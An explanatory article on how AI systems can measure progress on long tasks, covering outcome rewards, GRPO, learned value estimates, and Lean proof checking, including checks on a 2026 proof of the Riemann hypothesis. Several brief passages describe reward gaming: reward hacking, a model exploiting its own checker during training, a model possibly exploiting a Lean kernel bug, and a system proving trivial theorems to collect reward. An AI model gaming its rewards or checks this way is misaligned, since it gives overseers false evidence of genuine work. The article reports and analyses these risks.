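# How an AI system can tell whether it is making progress on a long task: external checks and self-computed signals

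## What is a progress signal, and why do long tasks need one?

A progress signal is a score that estimates how much closer unfinished work has come to its goal. An AI system needs one when it spends hours or days on a single task, such as proving a theorem or repairing a large program, and success can be confirmed only at the end. Some signals come from outside the system, such as a proof checker's result, a test run, a measurement, or an expert's opinion. The system computes others from its own output, for instance by counting how often its separate attempts agree.

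Suppose an AI system has from nine in the morning until evening to solve one problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first perfect AI score at the contest, a year after systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points. But graders give these scores only after the work is over. By noon the system has perhaps a hundred pages of attempts, including a lemma that seems to hold and two approaches it has dropped. The page count doesn't show whether it is closer to a solution than it was at nine, because all hundred pages could follow a dead end, or the key idea could already be on page three.

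### Correctness and progress

Checking whether finished work is correct is different from checking whether unfinished work is getting closer to the goal. A verifier is a procedure that takes a piece of work and returns a judgement of it. A flawless verifier for finished proofs would reject both the nine o'clock draft and the noon draft, since neither is a proof yet.

A puzzle from George Polya's *How to Solve It* (1945) shows that the two questions can have very different answers. The task is to write numbers that use each of the ten digits exactly once and add up to 100. A first try, 19 + 28 + 37 + 46 + 50, comes to 180. A better one, 19 + 28 + 30 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4, comes to 99. The puzzle has no solution, but anyone who scores the attempts by their distance from 100 will see the error shrink from 80 to 1 and conclude that a solution is close. To see why none exists, let t be the sum of the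 digits in the tens place. All ten digits sum to 45, so the digits in the units place sum to 45 − t, and the total is 10t + (45 − t) = 9(t + 5). The total is therefore always a multiple of 9, which 100 is not.

Progress on this puzzle doesn't show up in the score. Polya writes that after enough failed tries, a solver may suspect that 100 is impossible and can then try to prove it. *Problem Solving via Polya*, an online summary of such advice, lists subtler signs of progress, such as a more complete connection between what the problem gives and what it asks for, and adds that reading these signs takes experience.

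Engineers of long-running systems often separate the two questions. In *Goal2Skill* (2026), which studies robots that handle objects over many steps, a verifier checks the current sub-task at regular intervals and returns "ongoing" until the evidence shows that the sub-task is complete. After the last sub-task, the verifier still checks the overall goal, because the robot can finish its plan without achieving the goal.

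In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 practice tasks for software agents, each with a strict pass/fail verifier and a separate progress score between 0 and 1. They kept the code of the two graders apart so that a bug in one would not affect the other. In one group of eight attempts, the task was to build a data warehouse, a kind of organised database. Two attempts submitted an incomplete warehouse, five ran out of context (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once), and one built the complete warehouse but never submitted it. All eight score zero if only a passing submission counts.

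### Rewards, rollouts and values

The precise terms for this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns by trying. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. A reward is a numerical score for what the model did. An outcome reward is given once, at the end, for the finished result, and is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. When a program can check the result, researchers call the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, includes executable feedback and formal validation among the possible checks.

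Grading a point partway through a task requires knowing its value, which is the expected final reward from that point. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability that the attempt will succeed from there. The Q-value is the expected final reward after taking a given action at a given point, so comparing Q-values shows which action leaves the better chance of success. If someone could measure the value of the olympiad draft and found that it rose from 2% at nine to 15% at noon, the system would have made progress, regardless of how the pages looked.

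Progress is then a change in value, an idea researchers had before language models could do much mathematics. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020), from research on tutoring software, scores each state of a student's solution and measures progress against both the previous state and the start. The two measures can differ because a student can improve on the previous state and still be no better off than at the start. *AutoPSV* (2024) applies the idea to language models. Its scorer is trained on partial solutions, each labeled only by whether the final answer was correct. Trained ideally, the scorer estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from a given partial solution, and *AutoPSV* grades each step by the relative change in that score from the previous step.

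The value in this definition depends on who continues the task. Half a proof may be nearly enough for an expert but useless to a beginner. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fixing a strong reference model as the one that continues. It studies step-level signals (also called dense or process supervision), which score individual steps, and tests whether a signal ranks the possible actions in the same order as the reference model's Q-values. That test is sensible for choosing the next move but too weak for the olympiad question, because a signal could rank the moves available at noon perfectly and carry no information about whether the work is in a better state at noon than at nine.

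### Why outcome rewards thin out

True values are rarely available, so much of today's training compares outcome rewards instead. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, say eight, and each attempt, or rollout, is scored relative to the group. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*). Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

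If one rollout in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.4, whether it nearly succeeded or never got started. If none succeeds, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the eight rollouts.

Long tasks make such empty groups common. Take a task of 100 steps, let the model get each step right 95% of the time, and suppose that a single wrong step ruins the result. A rollout succeeds with probability 0.95^100, about 0.6%. A group of eight contains no success with probability (1 − 0.0059)^8, about 95%. With the same model and other lengths the figures are:

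| Steps in the task | Rollouts that succeed | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 99.97% |

On a 100-step task, the average rollout gets about nineteen steps right before its first mistake, and about four in a thousand get past step ninety and then fail. Every rollout that fails scores zero, no matter how far it got.

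This calculation is simplified, because real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes. Small gains in reliability also make a large difference. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and only about 3% of groups of eight contain no success. But the problem still occurs in practice. Hu and colleagues put the success rate of untrained open models on long tasks at roughly 10% or lower. At a 10% success rate, 43% of groups of eight contain no success, and at 1%, 92% contain none.

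Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the loss directly. They used GRPO to train a small language model on household chores in a text-only simulation, such as heating or cleaning an object. It succeeded on 77% of short tasks and 54% of long ones, where "long" meant only that the best solution took more than seven actions. Throughout training, 39–47% of rollouts reached at least one milestone, such as picking up an object, but then failed and received the same reward as rollouts that achieved nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that over 73% of rollouts, all the failures, yield no learning signal. However, a failed rollout does get a negative advantage when another in its group succeeds, which can be worse than no signal if most of its steps were right. The same action in the same situation often earned credit in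 one rollout and blame in another, depending on what happened later. At the peak, this happened with more than 40% of the actions they could compare.

Very easy tasks waste effort too. When all eight rollouts succeed, the advantages are again zero, and Xia and colleagues show that a mixed group is most likely on tasks the model solves half the time. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) attributes the problem with both very hard and very easy tasks to the 0-or-1 reward, which contains no information about how a rollout reached its answer. Tasks on which every rollout fails may well do more harm. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) and found that the larger the share of problems with no correct rollout, the worse the model's relative performance (a correlation of −0.86). This correlation doesn't establish the direction of causation, since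 a weaker model will also fail more problems outright.

### External and intrinsic signals

So we need something other than the final result to measure progress partway through a task. An external signal depends on something the system does not produce, while an intrinsic signal uses only the system's own probabilities, samples or judgements. The table classifies the most common signals by who computes them, what information they use, and whether they shift as the model changes. Lean, in the second row, is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

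| Signal | Who computes it | What it rests on | Does it shift as the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | A short program | A stored correct answer | No |
| Lean | Lean's proof checker | The rules of logic and the formal statement | No |
| Unit tests (small automatic checks of code) | A test runner | How the code behaves on chosen inputs | No, as long as the tests stay fixed |
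| LLM judge, separate model | Another language model | That model's training, plus any reference solution | No, as long as the judge stays fixed |
| LLM judge, same model | The system | Its own judgement | Yes |
| Majority vote | A program that counts answers | The system's own samples | Yes |
| Confidence | A program that reads off probabilities | The system's own probabilities | Yes |

Whether a signal is external depends on where its information comes from, rather than on what computes it. In a majority vote, the program that counts the answers is impartial, but all the answers come from the system, so a mistake that the system makes most of the time wins the vote. An LLM judge (a language model that grades work) is external when it is a separate model, but only weakly, because two models with similar training may well share blind spots. Unit tests that an agent wrote for its own code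 are a mixed case, because the computer actually runs the code but the agent chose what to test.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort rewards by source in much the same way. They class confidence and majority votes as intrinsic, and proof checkers and code execution as external. They emphasize most whether the signal changes as the model trains. A compiler works equally well on code from strong and weak models, but a model's confidence changes with every update, including updates that used confidence as the reward.

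He and colleagues depart from the definition above in one case. They count a model that checks its own answers as an external source of reward, because they consider checking an answer a different and easier task than finding it. Under the definition above, this reward is intrinsic, since the same model produces the verdict without using any outside fact. Their own experiment gives some reason for caution. When they trained a model on its own verdicts about arithmetic puzzles, the reward became less accurate at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its checker, and then recovered. A fixed checker can also have flaws, but training would not change them. When comparing papers, it is safer to check what each signal is based on before trusting its label.

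External signals help because their errors are at least partly separate from the system's own. They can still be wrong, as when a final-answer check passes a correct number that came from bad reasoning. Intrinsic signals are also useful, since a confident model is often right.

### The generation–verification gap

The argument of He and colleagues relies on the generation–verification gap, a real difference between how well a system can produce a solution and how well it can check one. For example, people who can't recall a former neighbour's name can often pick it out of a list easily. A standard example in mathematics is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. With twenty points, all linked to one another, there are about 60 quadrillion different round trips. If most of the links are missing, perhaps only one of those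 trips is still possible, and finding it can be hard. Checking a proposed round trip only requires looking up whether each of its twenty links exists.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a verifier can also generate answers, by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. The gap between checking and generating is therefore the computation needed for search, and whether some cleverer method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question in computer science. But a system can learn to check answers without learning to find them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a version of this for language models that double as graders, scoring an answer by how much more probable training has made it. Such a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of writing a right one grows by no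 more than a constant factor, so a negligible chance can stay negligible.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. In every model family, the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. Further training on unrelated material impaired their ability to state facts much more than their ability to confirm them. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new one, the models stated the new answer and confirmed both it and the old one, which makes their confirmations a poor guide to which answer is correct.

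A checker's accuracy can also be misleading. On the 100-step task, a checker that rejects everything is right 99.4% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a checker could get by always giving the more common verdict.

Checking is easiest relative to searching when there is a finished candidate to check, and partway through a task there isn't one. To establish that half a proof can be completed, one generally has to find the other half or have a good reason to think it exists. This requires either more searching or an estimate of how the search would end, so much of the advantage of checking finished work is lost.

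### Training a model and steering one

People use progress signals in two ways. One is in training, where thousands of updates make rollouts with better scores more likely. Random errors in the signal tend to average out over so many rollouts, but the model may learn to exploit a consistent error and raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In steering, the system leaves the model unchanged and uses the signal during a single task to decide which draft to continue, when to go back and when to stop. *QLASS* (2025) uses estimated Q-values to guide an agent's choice at each step as it shops on a simulated website or carries out simulated experiments. On the 100-step task, a system with only a check at the end needs about 170 full rollouts on average to get one success, or some 17,000 steps. With a perfect check after every step and the chance to redo a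 wrong one, it needs about 105 steps. No real signal is perfect, though, and a single bad score can make the system abandon the only approach that would have worked.

A signal that suits training may also be unavailable when the system is in use. Hu and colleagues' progress score compares an agent's files with a complete correct solution, which they have because they generated each solution first and built the task backwards from it. Someone could score work on an old olympiad problem in a similar way by looking up the official solution. An open conjecture has no known solution to compare against, and it may be unclear whether the statement is true.

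## What can an outside check establish in mathematics?

The simplest outside check in mathematics uses problems with published answers, such as past olympiad problems. A short program finds the final answer in a model's text and compares it with the published one. Most research problems ask for a proof instead, and the strongest automatic check for those is verifying a formal proof written in a language such as Lean.

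### Matching final answers

The model is instructed to put its answer in a fixed place, usually a box, and a typical grading program copies whatever is there. The program then compares this with the stored answer as text. If the texts differ, an algebra program can subtract one expression from the other and test whether the difference simplifies to zero.

Both extraction and comparison can go wrong. A grader may reject a right answer (a false negative) because the model left out the box, added a unit, or wrote 0.5 when the stored answer was 1/2 and the grader compares only text. False positives, where the grader accepts a wrong answer, are harder to spot. For example, e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth below the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. If the stored answer is the whole number and the model answers e^(π√163), a grader that compares them as ordinary computer numbers, which hold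 about 16 digits, will treat them as equal. More careful programs make fewer such errors but can't remove them all. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal, if the formulas may combine a variable and a few constants with exponentials, sines and absolute values.

Even a perfect comparison of answers does not check the reasoning. A model asked for the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x might argue that the expression stays the same when x and 1/x trade places, so the minimum must be where they are equal, at x = 1, which gives 2. The answer is correct, but the argument is invalid. The same argument would give 1 as the smallest value of (x + 1/x − 3)², but that expression equals 0 when x + 1/x = 3.

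Blind guessing almost never works in contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a model can work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and use it to get an answer without proving that it holds. This matters more on harder problems. Suppose that 10% of attempts without a sound solution still reach the right answer. If 80% of all attempts are sound, the grader passes 82%, and about one in forty of those passes is undeserved. If 5% are sound, it passes 14.5%, and about two thirds of those passes are undeserved. A reward based on final answers is therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems, where a model has most to learn.

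### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the user writes a statement and then a series of commands known as tactics. After each tactic Lean displays the open goals, which are the claims still to prove, together with the facts available for proving them. This short proof shows that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n:

```
import Mathlib

theorem product_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k := by
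  induction n with
  | zero => exact ⟨0, rfl⟩
  | succ m ih =>
    obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ih
    exact ⟨k + m + 1, by linarith⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems. The `theorem` line names the proof and states the claim that for every n there is a k with n(n + 1) = 2k. At this point there is one open goal.

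The `induction` line replaces the goal with two: prove the claim for 0, and prove it for m + 1 given that it holds for m. The `zero` line proves the claim for 0 with k = 0, and `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides of the equation, 0 × 1 and 2 × 0, and confirm that they are equal.

The `succ` line starts the case for m + 1 and names the available fact `ih`. The `obtain` line unpacks that fact into a number k and the equation m(m + 1) = 2k, named `hk`. The proof now needs a number whose double is (m + 1)(m + 2). The last line supplies k + m + 1, and `linarith`, an automatic procedure for arithmetic, proves that it works, because (m + 1)(m + 2) equals m(m + 1) + 2(m + 1), which is 2k + 2(m + 1). No goals remain. If the last line had supplied k + m instead, `linarith` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error there. The number of open goals rose from one to two before it fell to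 zero, so counting them is a poor measure of progress.

Lean tactics such as `linarith` are complicated programs, and some surely contain bugs. Each tactic adds its part to a proof term, which records every inference in the argument, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks the finished term. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small trusted component that every proof has to pass. A bug in a tactic can therefore keep the user from getting a valid proof, but it shouldn't get an invalid one accepted.

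Acceptance therefore guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms by its rules of logic. Most of Mathlib rests on three axioms: statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and objects linked by a given relation become equal when one groups them by that relation. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly if standard set theory remains so when one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinity. Few mathematicians worry about that assumption.

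A programming mistake in the kernel is a more practical worry. In July 2026, such a mistake led the kernel to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported, according to Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean now comes with four additional kernels. The AI model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, along with a proof that it is consistent, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Still, a false theorem could get past both kernels only if the official kernel were wrong about the theorem and con-leche were also wrong, despite its proof.

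### Whether the statement is the intended one

A proof assistant's kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses what the author meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes these questions and advises extra checks for possibly misleading proofs, including any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed.

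The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. Two lines of code seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because stating something false is not an error.

That slip would do little damage, because nobody could prove the misstated theorem. The dangerous misstatements make a theorem easier to prove. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. No natural number n therefore satisfies n − 5 < 0, and if a theorem assumes this condition, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

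Reading the statement is easy when Mathlib already contains the definitions it uses, but otherwise it can be a large job. Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is some evidence, because if the definitions had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a mistake had made the theorem weaker, it would still be provable.

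Sometimes the formalized theorem isn't the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count, 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves a corollary from the same paper.

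A verified formal proof of the correct statement doesn't establish that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, had a model write a proof in ordinary prose and then translate it into Lean, while a person compared only the premises and the conclusion. They point out that Lean then checks only the translation, so the model could have made an error in the prose and avoided it in the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof.

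### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that every zero of the zeta function lies on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that came out of months of guided work with Claude. It consists of 175,187 files and, by the count in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, 17,374,215 lines. There was no paper to referee because, as Alpöge explained according to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

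Mathematicians elsewhere began checking the files the same day. Rubinstein (2026) reports the first four checks below in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. These four finished without errors on 21 November. The fifth comes from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
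| Full compile | Missing files and steps that fail | All 175,187 files compile |
| List of axioms | Unproved assumptions, including any gap with the placeholder "sorry" | Only Lean's three standard axioms appear |
| Kernel replay | Results that got into the compiled files without passing the kernel | The kernel accepts all 175,187 files |
| Second kernel, nanoda | A bug in Lean's own kernel | nanoda accepts all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems need |
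| Comparison of statements | A valid proof of some other theorem | All five main theorems match |

The list of axioms matters because Lean compiles a proof that contains "sorry" with only a warning. The kernel replay matters because a Lean file can run its own programs while it compiles, and a hostile program could add results that the kernel had not checked.

Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. This connection is less worrying because the kernels produce the verdicts, and anyone can rerun them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the day after the release, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. The independent kernels then read that file, which can't run any code.

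The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was older than the proof and came from other people. It is part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and a comparison program confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly this statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

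Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how the formal statement came to include the condition that s is not 1. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the statement left the condition out, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false. Because the value isn't 0, adding the condition doesn't change whether the statement is true.

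The release includes four further theorems, which have had less scrutiny. One restates the original hypothesis, and the other three extend it to a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. The release uses its own statements for these three. One covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it also included a real part of 0, because some of these functions have a column of zeros there. Rubinstein published an explanation of why the statements are the right ones. To know what the 17 million lines prove, a person has to read about twenty lines and the definitions behind them.

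On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. It also passed Rubinstein's checks, which this time used six kernels and took five hours. Artificial Wasteland reports that the text of the theorem statements is identical in both releases, but the releases use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found differences in some of the lower-level definitions and had not formally checked that the versions are equivalent. Nobody suspects a problem, but identical statements can have different meanings if the library definitions they rely on differ.

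### Acceptance before understanding

In their statement, the communities say they are fully confident that the proof is correct and look forward to work that will explain its ideas. Normally a referee follows the argument first and declares it sound on that basis. Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable account with the help of several AI models. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it does not fully prove, relying on the Lean code for what is missing.

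A kernel's acceptance of a proof also doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who observes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 as readily as anything else. An AI system rewarded for every accepted theorem could therefore collect a lot of reward by proving trivial ones.

### What the check costs

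Checking a proof takes little computation compared with finding it. con-leche checked the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. But checking does require a large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

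Translating mathematics into Lean has always been the laborious part. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. As recently as November 2025, Le Duc and Liberti warned readers not to assume yet that any of their AI-written proofs were correct, partly because formalising them was taking much longer than expected.

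Translating a proof into Lean now takes much less work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run of about eleven days in which Claude did the whole translation. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that translating a paper with AI was far from trivial in February 2026. Within a month, Taylor and a colleague had done it for two of their own papers, and more than a dozen others in their field have followed. The work still requires a frontier model and someone who can read the statements, which Taylor learned to do in roughly ten hours of classes. The AI-written code is also enormous, and De Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels won't scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people now propose.

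A kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so its verdict doesn't become less reliable as the prover becomes more persuasive. Language-model graders offer no such assurance. However, Breitner writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel, and that some people began to wonder whether a model might exploit one instead of doing the proof. Breitner had not seen a model try this without being asked. So far, the bug-finding has mostly made the kernels stronger.

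The verdict is a very coarse progress signal, though. A 17-million-line proof missing one lemma fails, just as an empty file does. Taylor partly gets around this by having Lean check a long paper in pieces. A paper of over a hundred pages on differential equations typically divides into five or six nearly independent parts, and once Lean has accepted one, the authors can take bigger risks with the others. Each acceptance covers only that part, and the authors still have to make the parts fit together at the end.

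## How can a system tell that an unfinished proof is getting closer?

A program that searches for a proof has to choose which of its unfinished attempts to continue. To do that, it needs a score that rises a little with each small improvement. Lean's pass-or-fail check doesn't provide one, so the designers of proof-search systems have built substitute scores.

### Counting open goals

The substitute that takes the least computation is counting the gaps in a proof sketch, which Lean already reports. A proof sketch is a Lean proof with each gap marked "sorry". Lean checks everything around the gaps, so if a sketch compiles, filling every gap completes the proof. The number of gaps left therefore seems to measure how far the proof is from complete.

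The distance left to the end of a proof is a useful measure of progress when the plan is known to work. When Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic marked when Claude finished notable theorems, such as Mazur's theorem. Mathematicians already knew that these theorems lead to the goal, so finishing each one brought the proof closer to completion.

For an open problem, nobody knows whether the plan works, and the gaps can differ enormously in size. Anyone can write a proof sketch of the Riemann hypothesis with a single gap by stating the hypothesis as a lemma, writing "sorry" in place of its proof, and deriving the theorem from the lemma in one line. Judged by the number of gaps, this sketch is closer to done than a sound plan with thirty routine estimates left to prove.

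A system can also reward exploration instead of estimating the distance to a finished proof. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes RMaxTS, which gives the search a bonus whenever a tactic leads to a new proof state. The bonus keeps the search from revisiting the same states, but a wrong direction offers as many new states as a right one.

### Estimating the steps that remain

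*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to estimate how much of a proof is left. AlphaProof was the core of the system that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. It gets a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies. The return from a proof state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so a state that needs twelve more tactics has a return of −12. A network with 3 billion parameters takes the current goals and known facts as input and outputs tactics to try and an estimate of the return. This estimate is a value in the sense defined earlier, except that it measures remaining steps instead of the chance of success. A tree search tries tactics from many states and spends most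 of its effort on those with the best estimates.

Proofs often split, as the short proof about n(n + 1) did when induction turned one goal into two. Suppose a tactic leaves three subgoals that need 3, 5 and 40 more tactics. AlphaProof uses the return of the longest branch, −40, rather than the sum of all three, −48. If the system then proves the two easy subgoals, the number of open goals falls from three to one, but the return stays at −40.

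According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the search also starts with the subgoal that has the worst estimate. All three subgoals need proofs, so if the forty-step one can't be proved, any time spent on the others is wasted.

The network first learns from human proofs in Mathlib. It then improves by trying to prove or disprove statements from a set of about 80 million, which a language model produced from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Lean checks whether each attempt succeeded, so the training signal comes from outside the network. On a new problem, nothing external checks the network's estimate of how many steps remain. That estimate may be far off for a state unlike anything in training, and any number is wrong for a state from which no proof exists.

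By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations each, a level that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search. Better tactic suggestions account for some of that gain. *Reap* (2026) isolates the effect of the value estimate in a smaller prover by setting the estimate to zero for every state and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. On the 193 competition problems that both versions solved, the version with the learned value found shorter proofs. Because this comparison covers only problems that both versions solved, it can't show whether the estimate helps the prover find harder proofs.

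### Practising on variants

When search alone isn't enough, AlphaProof can train for the specific problem it is trying to solve. It generates a large set of variants, some simpler than the target and some more general, and runs reinforcement learning on them, with Lean checking every attempt. The target gives no positive feedback until the system solves it, but the system can solve some of the variants sooner and learn from those successes.

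Hubert and colleagues tested their system on past olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the solve rate by more than 10 percentage points on each set. Training on variants added 15 more points but required up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

So practice on variants clearly improves the odds, but the number of variants solved is a poor measure of how close the system is to proving the target. Fermat proved the exponent-4 case of his Last Theorem in the seventeenth century, and Euler published a proof for exponent 3 in the eighteenth. The general proof came only in the 1990s and relied on mathematics that neither of them had.

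### Ranking sketches against each other

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses language models to judge which of several unfinished proofs looks most promising. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of the system. Each starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of a proof.

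The basic version, agent A, runs several subagents that share nothing. In each, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the sketch, Lean compiles it, and any error message goes back to the model for the next edit. If a session ends with gaps remaining, the model writes a comment on what it has learned, and the next session continues from that file. The other agents extend this loop.

| Agent | Addition to the basic loop |
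|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | AlphaProof, as a tool for filling single gaps |
| C | A shared pool of sketches that language models rank |
| D | Both AlphaProof and the ranked pool |

AlphaProof answers each request with a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is especially useful, because it establishes that a gap can't be filled as stated and that the sketch has to change. A failure is much less informative, since AlphaProof gets only a small search budget for each gap.

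In agents C and D, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven sketches at a time by how plausible the remaining gaps are, how clear the strategy is and how novel the approach is. It is instructed to allow gaps for routine work, to mark down a gap that hides the main idea, and not to assume a sketch is bad just because AlphaProof failed on it.

The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. It assigns each sketch a strength λ and assumes that sketch a beats sketch b with probability λₐ/(λₐ + λ_b). The rating is 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Two earlier attempts shown for one problem had ratings of 1520 and 1480, so the raters would prefer the first about 56% of the time. Each new session starts from one of the 64 highest-rated sketches, and the selection rule gives a bonus to those the system has tried less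 often.

Ratings like these only compare sketches with one another, so one sketch will rank first even if they all share an approach that can't lead to a proof.

### Nine Erdős problems and what they cost

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have written many of them in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 statements available in early February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970, and two others are variants of the listed problems. The success rate was low, about one in forty, but newer models have since overtaken the ones used.

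The team then ran all four agents on those nine problems, and the basic agent solved all of them. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the other seven. These costs exclude AlphaProof's computation, about $60 per problem, but including it wouldn't change the outcome beyond the margin of error.

The table gives success rates for the two problems on which D was cheaper and one on which it did badly. Each rate comes from ten attempts with ten subagents each. For A and B, the team formed these attempts by grouping 100 independent runs.

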